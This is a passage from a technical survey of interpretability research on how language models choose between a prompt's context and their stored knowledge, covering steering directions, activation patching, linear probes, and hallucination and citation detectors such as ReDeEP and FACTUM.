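Minder and colleagues then looked for the layers in which Llama takes in the instruction. They used activation patching, copying the attention outputs at the last position from a run on one prompt into a run on another that differed only in the instruction. Llama's 32 layers can be combined into more than four billion sets, so they extended the range of copied layers one layer at a time until the other prompt's answer appeared, then trimmed the range.

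Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. The context-based answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, so the earlier layers probably carry the instruction rather than the answer. Further tests suggested that layer 24 helps load whichever answer the instruction calls for. This would be consistent with the attention heads that switch between the two answers.

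To find that signal, they trained a direction $u$ at layer 16 while keeping the model's weights fixed. They adjusted $u$ until swapping the coordinate along it between two prompts with opposite instructions made the model give the other prompt's answer. They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the coordinate by hand, to 6 for the context and −6 for memory.

With the coordinate set this way, the fine-tuned model had a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when it had a written instruction. The same direction gave 73% in the ordinary instruction-following Llama, which had never been fine-tuned on the task, well above that model's accuracy with written instructions. In the base model, the direction gave 0% without examples, but more than the fine-tuned model's 83% with ten examples in the prompt.

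Minder and colleagues also measured the coordinate without changing it. Versions of Llama did the task better when the two instructions moved the coordinate's values further apart, with a correlation of 0.908. They found directions with similar properties in Gemma and Mistral, but had to train a separate one for each family. They conclude that one fundamental direction helps a model choose between its sources.

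The direction also worked on two kinds of question it was not trained on, arithmetic and questions that need an extra step of reasoning. Both the steering and the fine-tuning worked better when the model could copy the answer straight from the passage. For example, if the passage states that (5+1)/2 = 7, a model told to follow it only has to repeat the 7. If the passage instead states that 5+1 = 8, the model has to use the 8 in a further calculation.

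Steering towards memory was also harder than steering towards the context with other methods, as Yu and colleagues had found with attention heads. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their method, SpARE, removes features associated with one source and adds features associated with the other. On passages with substituted answers, it raised Llama3-8B's context-based answers from 42.7% to 77.7% and its memory-based answers from 26.6% to 47.5%. A version that made the same edit to every prompt, regardless of which features were already active, did hardly better than no edit, which is some evidence against a single control that can be set the same way for every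 prompt.

### How an unused direction can change the answer

A direction that reliably switches answers when edited may play no part in the unedited model's answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a 2023 paper on this illusion, illustrates it with a network of three units. The first unit changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second strongly affects the output but never changes. Only the third both changes with the input and affects the output.

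If the input rises by 2, the state goes from $(0, 0, 0)$ to $(2, 0, 2)$, and the output, which is twice the second unit plus the third, rises by 2. Exchanging the coordinate along a direction that mixes the first two units equally adds $(1, 1, 0)$ to the original state, which also raises the output by 2. The exchange has the same effect as the real pathway, but it works by changing the second unit, which the network never changes. So even an exchange of natural values can mislead if training was free to pick the direction.

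Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that training often picks directions with too much effect. They compared copying each learned direction with copying the model's whole state at the same place. Although the direction is only part of that state, copying it changed the output more at 16,489 of 18,221 places across six small models. In one example, a film review, copying the whole state at one word moved the answer about a tenth as far as replacing the entire review, while copying a learned direction at that word moved it 86% as far.

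Most of this excess came from the training objective, which kept rewarding a larger effect. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to target the effect that the network itself produces.

Minder and colleagues trained their direction with an objective of the first kind, so its 83% alone is not evidence that Llama chooses its source this way. Two of their other results support that claim. In a preliminary test, copying the whole state from the prompt with the opposite instruction also seemed to switch the answer after layer 16, which suggests that the choice passes through that state. The instructions also moved the coordinate without any editing. How much of the choice depends on this one direction is still uncertain.

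### Changing how authoritative a false claim sounds

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) addressed this uncertainty in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* by finding a direction without training it to change answers. Their prompts contain a false claim about a colour and differ only in how much authority they give it. One version reads "The grass is definitely purple", and another attributes the same claim to an unverified rumour. The model completes "The grass is", and the researchers compare its scores for 12 colours. Qwen2.5-7B gave the context-based answer to 90% of the high-authority prompts and 14% of the low-authority ones.

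They calculated the direction from prompts in which the claim was true, so that the context and the model's memory agreed. At each layer, they subtracted the average state for low-authority prompts from the average state for high-authority prompts and scaled the result to length one. Because these prompts contain no conflict, the direction cannot simply represent a choice the model has already made between two answers.

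Steering with it worked well. Adding four times the average difference at one layer raised context-based answers to the low-authority prompts from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the difference cut those to the high-authority prompts from 90% to 6%. But these edits are three or four times as large as the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, so Shih and colleagues went on to exchange natural values. For a low-authority prompt, the edit is

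$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,u$$

They made the opposite edit to the high-authority prompt and repeated both at eight layers. Their measure, gap closure, adds the two effects together. If $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the shares of context-based answers before the exchange, and the arrows mark prompts that received the other prompt's values, then

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

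A second task asked what objects are made of. Qwen gave context-based answers for about 49 of 84 objects with high authority and 2 of 84 with low authority, a gap of 47. Shih and colleagues measured a gap closure of 57% with a direction calculated from materials. To illustrate with made-up counts, if the exchange raised the low-authority count from 2 to 14 and lowered the high-authority count from 49 to 34, the changes of 12 and 15 would close 27/47 of the gap, or 57%.

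Gap closure can exceed 100%. If the coordinate accounted for the whole effect of authority, the exchange would turn 2 into 49 and 49 into 2, a gap closure of 200%. A closure of 57% therefore means each exchange produced, on average, a little under 30% of the effect of rewording the claim.

On colours, the exchange closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, so each exchange reproduced roughly a third of the effect in Qwen and 15% in OLMo. Random directions closed almost none of the gap. Shih and colleagues also used a stricter control, random directions that follow the natural spread of the model's activations. The authority direction had seven times the effect of the best of these in Qwen but only 1.2 times in Llama, and the difference in OLMo was marginal. The evidence that this direction matters is therefore strong for Qwen but weak for Llama and OLMo.

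Even in Qwen, one direction per layer leaves most of the effect unexplained. With four directions per layer, the average effect of an exchange on new colour facts rose from 33% to 84% of the full effect. However, directions built from shuffled authority labels did at least as well as the real pair in all 99 trials, and at least as well as the real set of four in 66 of 99. The extra directions influence the choice of source, but there is no good evidence that they represent authority.

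### Borrowing a direction from another topic

If a single direction decides which source wins, it should work whatever the question is about. Within the colour task, the direction generalised to other ways of expressing authority. Directions based on the wording, the credibility of the source, the evidence cited or the number of people who agreed could each steer prompts of the other kinds. First-person confidence was the exception. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" barely affected Qwen's answers, and a direction based on that change had little effect either.

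The result was different when Shih and colleagues used the direction from the colour task to exchange values between prompts about materials.

| Task | Direction from the same task | Direction from the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 57.4% | 8.5% |
| Colours | 73.6% | 21.4% |

The 73.6% and the 68% above come from separate runs. Measured against the 47-object gap, the borrowed colour direction shifted about 4 answers, compared with 27 for the materials direction and 2 for the best control. The borrowed materials direction did clearly better than its controls on colours, so some of the effect carries over between topics, but most does not.

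The values carried over much better than the direction. In another experiment on materials, the researchers kept the materials direction but inserted values taken from colour prompts. This closed 68% of the gap when they rescaled the values to the new task, and 76% when they didn't. It closed only 8% when they broke the link between the values and authority. Inserting the average value for high or low authority worked about as well as using values from individual prompts. Qwen therefore seems to respond to roughly how high the coordinate is, but the direction along which to measure it changes with the topic.

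### Authority that is easy to read but has little effect

The most important result for anyone building a detector comes from a third comparison, between facts about states and facts about countries. Shih and colleagues calculated the authority direction from one set and measured prompts from the other set along it. These measurements separated high-authority from low-authority prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.995 and 1.000. But exchanging values along that direction, one layer at a time, barely changed which source the model followed. The largest effect at any of the 28 layers was 0.014 when transferring one way between the sets and 0.038 the other way.

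These AUROC figures measure how well a probe can identify the wording of the prompt, which is already visible in the prompt, rather than the source of the answer. In a dataset where authoritative claims usually win, a probe that detects authority will appear to predict the source, even if the model did not act on what the probe detects.

The small effects are weaker evidence than they look, because single-layer exchanges also had less effect than eight-layer exchanges on colours, and Shih and colleagues did not try the eight-layer version on states and countries. They found stronger evidence of the problem without editing the model. When they added redundant sentences to the prompt, such as statements that each entity is itself, authority had much less influence on the answers. The gap between high and low authority fell from 45 to 12 percentage points for countries and from 49 to 7 for states.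 But the two wordings kept at least 90% of their difference along the direction, so a detector reading it would have given nearly the same scores despite the large change in the model's behaviour.

### How general is the knob?

The failed transfer from colours to materials does not refute Minder and colleagues. Shih and colleagues studied authority, which is one reason to believe a passage, whereas Minder and colleagues used instructions to ignore the context, which settle the matter. A model could represent authority differently for each topic and still combine it with other considerations into one general signal later. Shih and colleagues also calculated their own directions and did not test Minder and colleagues' direction from layer 16.

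The directions also differ in their training data. Minder and colleagues trained on 23 kinds of relation, while each direction that failed to transfer well came from a single narrow task. Averaging over many relations may cancel out whatever is specific to each one.

Two other studies support this explanation. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) built a steering vector from 27 kinds of relation by comparing sentences that made a false claim about the subject with sentences that only mentioned the false answer. The vector steered three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters in both directions on two other sets of questions, but very unevenly. Making a model copy from the context took a strength of 3. Making it answer from memory took a strength of 30 and worked only at the position of the false answer, where it also made the model's text less fluent. If a single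 direction decided which source wins, steering would presumably be about equally easy both ways. In the best case for Gemma2-2B, correct answers from memory rose from nearly zero to 66%, but the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model reached only 25% on the same questions.

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found directions on one set of relations by comparing runs in which the document stated the answer with runs in which it was irrelevant. They then steered the model while it read and answered questions about other relations, always against the instruction in the prompt. Steering towards memory still switched the source of 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's, and steering towards the document switched 85% and 73%. This is much better transfer than from colours to materials. But the method uses separate directions for every layer and for the question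 and the answer, and the researchers state that these do not amount to one global variable for the source.

In the same experiment, Afendulev and colleagues also steered the stored activations after the answer was finished, then asked the model where the answer had come from. This reversed at least 98.9% of its reports, even though the answer's source could no longer change. The direction may represent whether the model used the document, which is what a detector needs, or only whether a helpful document was present. Their tests could not distinguish between the two.

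Some evidence also counts against building directions from simple averages. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studied a related choice, between something's value in one setting, such as a painting, and its value in another. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering along an average difference did no better than steering at random, while a trained set of up to four directions gave full control and mostly carried over to other kinds of setting. Averages may therefore miss a general mechanism that training can find. But Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that training can also exaggerate a direction's effect, so neither method can settle the question alone.

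The studies give good evidence that low-dimensional edits can control which source a model follows, at least on short questions with one clear false claim. The evidence that a single direction normally determines this is much weaker. All the steering and exchange results here come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and most of the prompts state the false answer outright. A better test would use a direction trained on many topics, such as the one in Llama's layer 16. It would exchange the direction's natural values between ordinary questions without instructions, some answered from the context and some from memory. If the answers changed about as much as when the whole state is exchanged, that would be good evidence that the model uses the direction to choose between sources.

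## Can a classifier read the source from the model's internal states?

Detecting the source is easier than changing it, as the experiments that edit a direction try to do. A classifier only needs a difference in the activations between context-based and memory-based answers, even if that difference doesn't cause the model to choose one source over the other. Probes separate the two kinds of answer well on most test sets. But in nearly all of those sets, the answer appears in the prompt only when it came from the context, so a probe could score well just by detecting whether the answer is in the prompt.

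### How a probe learns from its labels

To train a probe, researchers run a model on many prompts, save its activations at a chosen position, and label each example "context" or "memory". The simplest probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies the saved vector $h$ by a vector of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

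Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer came from memory. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.5, $p$ is 0.82. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the examples labelled "memory" and low for the others.

A probe can learn to use any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to the source. If every memory example concerned a famous person and every context example an obscure one, a probe that detected fame would score perfectly. What a probe learns therefore depends on which examples researchers choose and how they label them. As the experiments on authority showed, a probe can also detect a property almost perfectly even when that property has little effect on the answer.

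### Labels taken from conflicts

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) labelled a model's activations by whether it followed the prompt or its memory when the two conflicted. They first had the model complete a sentence such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of" and recorded the answer as its memory, even if it was wrong. They then put a false statement in front of the same sentence, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", using false answers to which the model assigned a very low probability. They labelled the activations "context" if the model now answered "Japan" and "memory" if it repeated its original answer.

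The researchers discarded all other answers, some of which probably also came from memory. For example, Llama3-8B first gave "Oregon" as the location of Harney County's capital. When the prompt included a statement that put the capital in Taiwan, the model answered "Burns", which is the county seat and did not appear in the prompt.

Tighidet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activations from four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They sorted the facts into eight groups, such as geography and religion, and tested each classifier on a group it had not trained on, with equal numbers of both labels. The classifiers worked best on activations from the end of the repeated sentence, just before the answer. At that position, classifiers using feed-forward activations from the middle layers onwards predicted the source about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Attention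 outputs were less informative.

The classifiers could already predict the source to some extent at the false answer in the prompt, before the sentence the model had to complete. The model had not answered yet, so the classifiers must have used something that predicts the outcome, such as how familiar the subject is. In all four models, subjects that led to memory-based answers appeared more often in a large public text collection than those that led to context-based answers. A control probe on the prompt's first token scored about 50% in most models, but this does not rule out familiarity, because that token is often only a fragment of the subject's name.

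Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, classified answers by what they depended on inside the network. Their dataset, Fakepedia, consists of paragraphs that a language model wrote to support false facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. For each answer, they ran the model at least three times:

1. In the clean run, they recorded the internal states and the probability of the model's answer.
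2. In the corrupted run, they replaced the subject's tokens with special tokens that carry no text, which usually changed that probability.
3. In each restored run, they repeated the corrupted run but set one group of states back to its values from the clean run.

The effect of the restored states is the share of the lost probability that they recover:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

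If the probability of "Paris" is 0.6 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.4 in the restored run, the effect is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

In GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, feed-forward states at the last token of the subject had a large effect when the answer did not follow the paragraph. This fits earlier evidence that models look up stored facts there. No component stood out similarly when the answer followed the paragraph. Monea and colleagues summarised each trace in 18 numbers and trained a classifier on 4,000 GPT2-XL answers, half of them from the paragraph. It classified 92.8% of the test answers correctly, and the feed-forward effects at the last subject token were its most useful input.

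Tracing tests dependence more directly than a probe does, but it requires extra runs for every answer. Unlike Tighidet and colleagues, Monea and colleagues label any answer that does not match the paragraph as ungrounded, so "Naples", a wrong guess, would get the same label as "Paris", a recalled fact.

When the prompt and the model's memory conflict, checking whether an answer matches the prompt usually shows which one it came from, without a classifier. A probe would be more useful if it also worked when the text does not reveal the source, as when the two agree. Tighidet and colleagues left that case to future work.

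### Giving the model one source at a time

Brink, Boer and Ulmer designed AttriWiki to produce labels without a conflict. The model can answer each example from only one of the two sources. The procedure has four steps:

1. Software finds the names in passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, selects up to three per passage, leaving out numbers and dates.
2. Three differently worded prompts test whether the target model can produce each name without the passage. If any of them succeeds, the name counts as known.
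3. If the name is known, GPT-4o-mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it. If the name is unknown, it stays in the passage and GPT-4o-mini removes a different name, so that removal alone does not distinguish the two kinds of passage.
4. GPT-4o-mini adds an unfinished sentence, such as "The [description] is called", and the target model completes it.

Completions with a known name are labelled "memory", and those with an unknown name "context". The test in step 2 deliberately errs towards counting a name as known, because that mistake loses at most one example, whereas the opposite mistake would let the model draw on both memory and context. Some known names are probably still counted as unknown, because models store facts that they fail to recall when asked, as Calderon and colleagues found.

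The procedure yielded between 24,336 and 27,244 examples for each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Brink and colleagues saved the activations from every layer at the first token the model generated and at the last token of the name. Their main probe learns how much weight to give each layer:

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{\theta_\ell}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_k}}, \qquad \bar{h} = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{h} + b)$$

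Here $h_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$, and training sets $\theta_\ell$, $w$ and $b$. The softmax makes the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$ add up to one, so $\bar{h}$ is a weighted average of the layers' states. In a model with three layers and $\theta = (0, 2, 0)$, the middle layer gets 79% of the weight. For the first generated token, the trained probes gave the most weight to layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 19 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 28 in Qwen.

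The table gives each probe's macro-F1 on examples from Wikipedia articles it had not trained on. F1 combines precision with recall (the share of a class that the probe finds), and macro-F1 averages F1 over the two classes. The last column gives the scores of classifiers that saw only the words of the passage.

| Model | Final layer, first token | All layers, first token | All layers, end of name | Words only |
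|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.652–0.663 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.958 | 0.660–0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.935 | 0.648–0.675 |

Replacing the probe's last step with a small neural network raised the scores by about a point on average, to a maximum of 0.96.

The words-only classifiers beat guessing because the two groups of passages differ in wording. Passages for context examples more often contain phrases like "born in", while those for memory examples use more general encyclopedic words, such as "countries". Brink and colleagues consider this bias mild, and it is too small to explain the probes' scores. But the words-only classifiers never saw the answer, so they could not use a much stronger cue, whether the answer appears in the passage.

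### The source, or the answer's presence in the prompt?

In AttriWiki, the prompt contains the answer in every context example and in no memory example. A probe that detected only whether the model was repeating a name from the prompt would therefore score almost perfectly. The network probably contains this information. For example, GPT-2's head L10H7 suppresses words that the model is about to repeat.

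Brink and colleagues ran several more tests on two outside datasets. WebQuestions has factual questions without passages, and SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia passages that contain the answer. The table shows the results for the linear probe at the first generated token.

| Test | Is the answer in the prompt? | Intended label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions, no passage | No | Memory | 95.5–99.6% labelled memory |
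| SQuAD, fact unknown, original passage | Yes | Context | 91.8–99.6% labelled context |
| SQuAD, fact known, random passage | Normally no | Memory | 92% labelled memory |
| SQuAD, fact known, original passage | Yes | None | 87.1% labelled context |
| SQuAD, unrelated passage containing the answer | Yes | Memory | 72.4% accuracy |

The high scores in the top two rows are weak evidence on their own. Each dataset contains only one kind of answer, so a probe that only detected whether there was a passage would score 100% on both. When the passages were random, the probe still labelled most answers "memory", which rules out that explanation.

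When the model knew the fact and also had the original passage, the probe labelled 87.1% of answers "context". Brink and colleagues point out that a probe that only detected whether a fact was in memory would have labelled these answers "memory". They also conclude that models overwhelmingly use the context when either source would do. That doesn't follow, because the text of these answers doesn't show which source they came from, so the probe's labels can't be checked.

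A probe that detected only whether the answer was in the prompt would pass all four of these tests. The test in the last row checks for this by putting the answer in an unrelated passage. Brink and colleagues report this test only for Llama-3.1-8B, where the linear probe's accuracy was 72.4% and the small neural network's was 54.1%. They conclude that the network had learned to rely on repeated names, while the linear probe picked up a more robust signal.

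The test's design implies that "memory" is the right label for every answer. If so, a probe that detected only the answer's presence would score 0%, so both probes must also use something else. But the linear probe still labelled more than a quarter of the answers "context", compared with 8% for random passages. A probe that mislabels so many answers when they happen to appear in irrelevant text would be hard to rely on in a RAG system, where retrieved passages are usually on topic and often mention the answer in passing.

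Some of those alarms may have been correct. Brink and colleagues did not verify that the passages were irrelevant, and a passage that contains the answer may also contain evidence for it. Even a stray name can influence a model, as Kortukov and colleagues found when they put a wrong answer under the heading "Unrelated text". Deleting the name and running the model again would show whether the name had affected the answer.

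Another way to separate the two explanations is to keep the wording of the question and answer fixed and change only the activations. Afendulev and colleagues did this with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, asking each model to report its source instead of using a probe. As in their steering experiment, they edited the stored activations after the model had answered and before they asked for the report. Removing or replacing the document's activations never changed the report. But when they copied in the question-and-answer activations from a run with the same question and answer but a different document, the report always changed to match that run.

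The activations at the question and answer therefore carry information about the source that the words do not, and the model relies on that information when it reports a source. But the two runs also differed in whether the document stated the answer, so, as in the steering experiment, it remains unclear whether the activations record that the model used the document. Afendulev and colleagues also held the document fixed and varied the instruction about which source to use. Directions from that comparison could steer the reports too, but the researchers do not claim to have isolated a signal that the model used the document.

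### How the probe does on conflicts and errors

Brink and colleagues also tested their probe, without retraining it, on conflicts like those of Tighidet and colleagues. Its macro-F1 was 0.771 to 0.806, depending on the model, compared with 0.640 to 0.757 for Tighidet and colleagues' method on the same prompts. So a probe can detect the source in a conflict without being trained on conflicts. But these scores are well below the 0.91 to 0.92 it reached on AttriWiki. Comparing each answer with the prompt would also have classified the conflict answers almost perfectly, because the dataset's labels come from that same comparison.

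For Mistral and Llama, the probe did worst on facts about companies and their products, with scores of 0.369 and 0.541. For Qwen, it scored 0.633 on those facts and did worse only on 20 prompts about musical instruments, at 0.303. Brink and colleagues attribute the weakness on companies to the lack of training facts in AttriWiki about who owns which product; it contains almost none. This matters in practice because many companies use RAG to search their own files, which may resemble Wikipedia even less.

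They then tested whether the model made more errors when it used the wrong source. For known facts, they supplied a random passage, so the model should have answered from memory. For unknown facts, they supplied the original passage, so it should have answered from the context. When the probe indicated the wrong source, errors were up to 70% more common for known facts and about 30% more common for unknown ones. These are relative increases, so a 20% error rate would rise to as much as 34% for known facts and about 26% for unknown ones.

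A probe that detected only whether the answer appears in the prompt would probably find a similar link for known facts, because a wrong answer copied from a random passage is in the prompt and a correct answer recalled from memory normally isn't. Many answers were wrong even though the tested probe indicated the right source, so it cannot serve as a general error detector.

Running the probe takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. Building one took about ten hours on a single GPU for each model, plus a few dollars for GPT-4o-mini. The probe requires access to the activations, and a retrained model often needs a new one. Brink and colleagues say their method struggles with more natural text in which no single name is the answer. Other internal signals depend on whether the model saw the document in training, but *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) makes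 clear that these do not show where an individual answer came from.

### Scoring reading against recall

Some detectors for longer answers replace the full set of activations with a few scores. They treat attention as reading from the passages and feed-forward layers as recalling from memory. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to detect hallucinations in RAG, meaning statements that the retrieved passages contradict or do not support.

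Their external context score measures how closely a generated token matches the text that an attention head attended to. For each head, they take the 10% of passage tokens with the most attention and average those tokens' final-layer states into a vector $e$. The score is the cosine similarity between $e$ and the generated token's final state $x$, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

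$$E_h = \frac{e \cdot x}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert}$$

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. The researchers project the state before and after the layer onto the vocabulary, which gives two probability distributions, $q_{\text{before}}$ and $q_{\text{after}}$. They compare these using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

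$$P_\ell = \text{JSD}(q_{\text{before}} \,\Vert\, q_{\text{after}})$$

The hallucination score adds up the recall scores and subtracts the reading scores:

$$H = \alpha \sum_{\ell \in F} P_\ell \; - \; \beta \sum_{h \in A} E_h$$

$F$ is a set of feed-forward layers, and $A$ is a set of heads that tend to copy. Both were chosen because their scores correlate with hallucination. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, and the method averages $H$ over the tokens of the response. A second version works on chunks of text instead of single tokens.

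Sun and colleagues tested both versions on two datasets, RAGTruth and Dolly, in which people had marked the hallucinations. The AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.84. The table compares the better version in each case with the best other method they tried.

| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: best other | Dolly: ReDeEP | Dolly: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
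| Llama2-13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

On RAGTruth, most of the performance came from the reading score. In the token version, the reading score alone had an AUROC of 0.723 to 0.804, and adding the recall score raised it by 0.01 to 0.02. The recall score alone had an AUROC of 0.610 to 0.721.

A model can get a low reading score even when it attended to the right text. In 77.5% of Llama2-7B's hallucinations, the model had attended to the relevant part of the passage, as judged by GPT-4o. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model usually lost the information later in the computation. This is further evidence that a model can attend to a passage without drawing its answer from it.

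The chunk version's reading score is also partly a comparison of texts. It uses attention to match parts of the response with parts of the passage, then measures their similarity with a separate text-embedding model. A high score therefore means that the response resembles the text the model attended to, which is closer to corroborative than to contributive attribution.

The recall score has a similar weakness, because a feed-forward layer can change a prediction without recalling a fact. Sun and colleagues compared hallucinated responses with truthful responses to questions that the model could also answer unaided, and found lower recall scores in the truthful ones. Having the answer in memory evidently does not raise the score by itself. The researchers describe both scores as intuitive proxies that may not be exact.

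They also tried scrambling the attention of the copying heads or amplifying the selected feed-forward layers tenfold. Either change reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same change to comparable components did. This shows that those components matter for accurate responses, but it doesn't show that a high score on a particular response means the response came from memory.

The larger obstacle to using ReDeEP for attribution is that its labels mark hallucinations rather than sources. If a model ignores a passage about Warsaw and recalls "Warsaw" from memory, the response counts as truthful, but if it misreads a sentence about Poland's former capital and answers "Kraków", that counts as a hallucination, even though the passage caused it. A detector trained on these labels learns to accept the memory-based answer and flag the context-based one.

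### Is memory to blame for wrong citations?

Sun and colleagues attribute hallucinations partly to feed-forward layers adding too much stored knowledge. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) argue that this explanation is incomplete for one kind of error, in which the model cites a document that does not support its claim. They had Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B write reports from 15 documents and add a numbered citation to each sentence. A larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported the claim, and it agreed with two human assessors about as well as the assessors agreed with each other.

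They calculated four scores at the token for the citation number. Here $a_j$ is the attention on token $j$, $x_j$ is that token's final-layer state, and $x$ is the citation token's final-layer state. The vectors $v_{\text{attn}}$ and $v_{\text{ffn}}$ are what a layer's attention and feed-forward parts add to the residual stream.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Context alignment | $\cos\left(\sum_j a_j x_j,\; x\right)$, over document tokens | How closely the citation token matches the document text attended to |
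| First-token attention | $a_1$ | Attention on the first token of the input |
| Parametric force | $\lVert v_{\text{ffn}} \rVert$ | The size of the feed-forward update |
| Pathway alignment | $\cos(v_{\text{attn}}, v_{\text{ffn}})$ | Whether the two updates point the same way |

Models often put a lot of attention on the first token even when it carries little information. Dassen and colleagues included that token because earlier work suggested that attending to it helps a model combine information from long inputs.

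They argue that ReDeEP's reading score mixes the documents with the rest of the prompt, that projecting intermediate states onto the vocabulary, as ReDeEP does, is unreliable, and that neither of its scores measures how attention and feed-forward layers interact. The first criticism does not fit ReDeEP's published formula, which covers only the retrieved text.

On the 8B model, a logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.737 using all four scores and 0.536 using ReDeEP's two scores. That gap overstates the improvement, because ReDeEP's scores reached 0.613 with a different classifier, and a simple measure of the model's uncertainty reached 0.671 without any training. On the 3B model, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.715 with all four scores and 0.668 with ReDeEP's two.

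Only 107 of the 8B model's 572 citations were wrong, so even the best detector raised many false alarms. It caught 68.8% of the wrong citations, but about two of every three citations it flagged were correct (33.4% precision). On the 3B model, where 93 of 301 citations were wrong, precision was 48.4%.

In both models, Dassen and colleagues found that feed-forward updates were smaller when the citation was wrong. If too much recall caused wrong citations, those updates should have been larger. They suggest that the model uses its stored knowledge to confirm what it has read, and that wrong citations result from poor coordination between attention and feed-forward layers.

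The finding is a good reason not to treat strong feed-forward activity as a warning sign. It is weaker evidence that memory helps with citations, because the size of a layer's update does not show what the layer added. The prompt determines which document is number 1, so the model cannot have learned that in training. At a citation number, the feed-forward layers may be processing information that attention has just brought in. Calling that activity "parametric" assumes that it comes from memory, which is what the score is supposed to determine.

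The pattern that marked a correct citation also differed between the two models. In the 3B model, attention and feed-forward updates were more closely aligned for correct citations than for wrong ones, but in the best classifier for the 8B model they were less aligned. Dassen and colleagues suggest that components specialise as models grow. However, they used all the components of the smaller model and only the most predictive quarter of those in the larger one, so model size may not be the reason. A high alignment score could therefore indicate a correct citation in one model and a wrong one in another, so each new model would need its own labelled citations to train a classifier.

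## What can be learned by removing the context?

A more direct way to test whether a passage affected the answer is to run the model again without it and measure how much the predictions change. Unlike a probe, this method needs no labelled answers to train on. It also tests for a causal effect, because the two runs differ only in the passage.

### Measuring the change at one token

We have to compare the two runs on the same answer. If we asked again without the passage, the model might word its reply differently, and the tokens would no longer line up. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a translation model that writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" when it has the preceding sentences and "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" when it doesn't. The paper uses forced decoding to avoid this problem. It feeds the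 answer written with context into the run without context and records the probability that the model gives each token. Because the answer already exists, one forward pass scores all of it.

At each position this produces two probability distributions over the vocabulary, $P_c$ with the context and $P_0$ without it. The simplest comparison looks only at the token $t$ that the model actually produced:

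$$\text{log ratio} = \log \frac{P_c(t)}{P_0(t)}$$

Adding the log ratios of all the tokens gives the context contrast for the whole answer. Two other measures compare the full distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\text{KL}(P_c \,\Vert\, P_0) = \sum_v P_c(v) \log \frac{P_c(v)}{P_0(v)}$$

and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_c + P_0)$:

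$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P_c \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P_0 \,\Vert\, M)$$

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has no upper limit, and it grows very large when a token that is likely with the context is almost impossible without it. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) never exceeds one bit and is the same whichever distribution comes first.

The table applies the three measures to made-up probabilities. The first token is the notice period in a private contract, and the other two come from the passages about Poland. In the first two rows, all the remaining probability goes to one other token. In the last row, the passage raises "London" from 0.001 to 0.44, and the rest goes to a third token.

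| Token and passage | With passage | Without | Log ratio | KL | JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "60", contract with a 60-day notice period | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 2.38 | 0.62 |
| "Warsaw", passage says Warsaw | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
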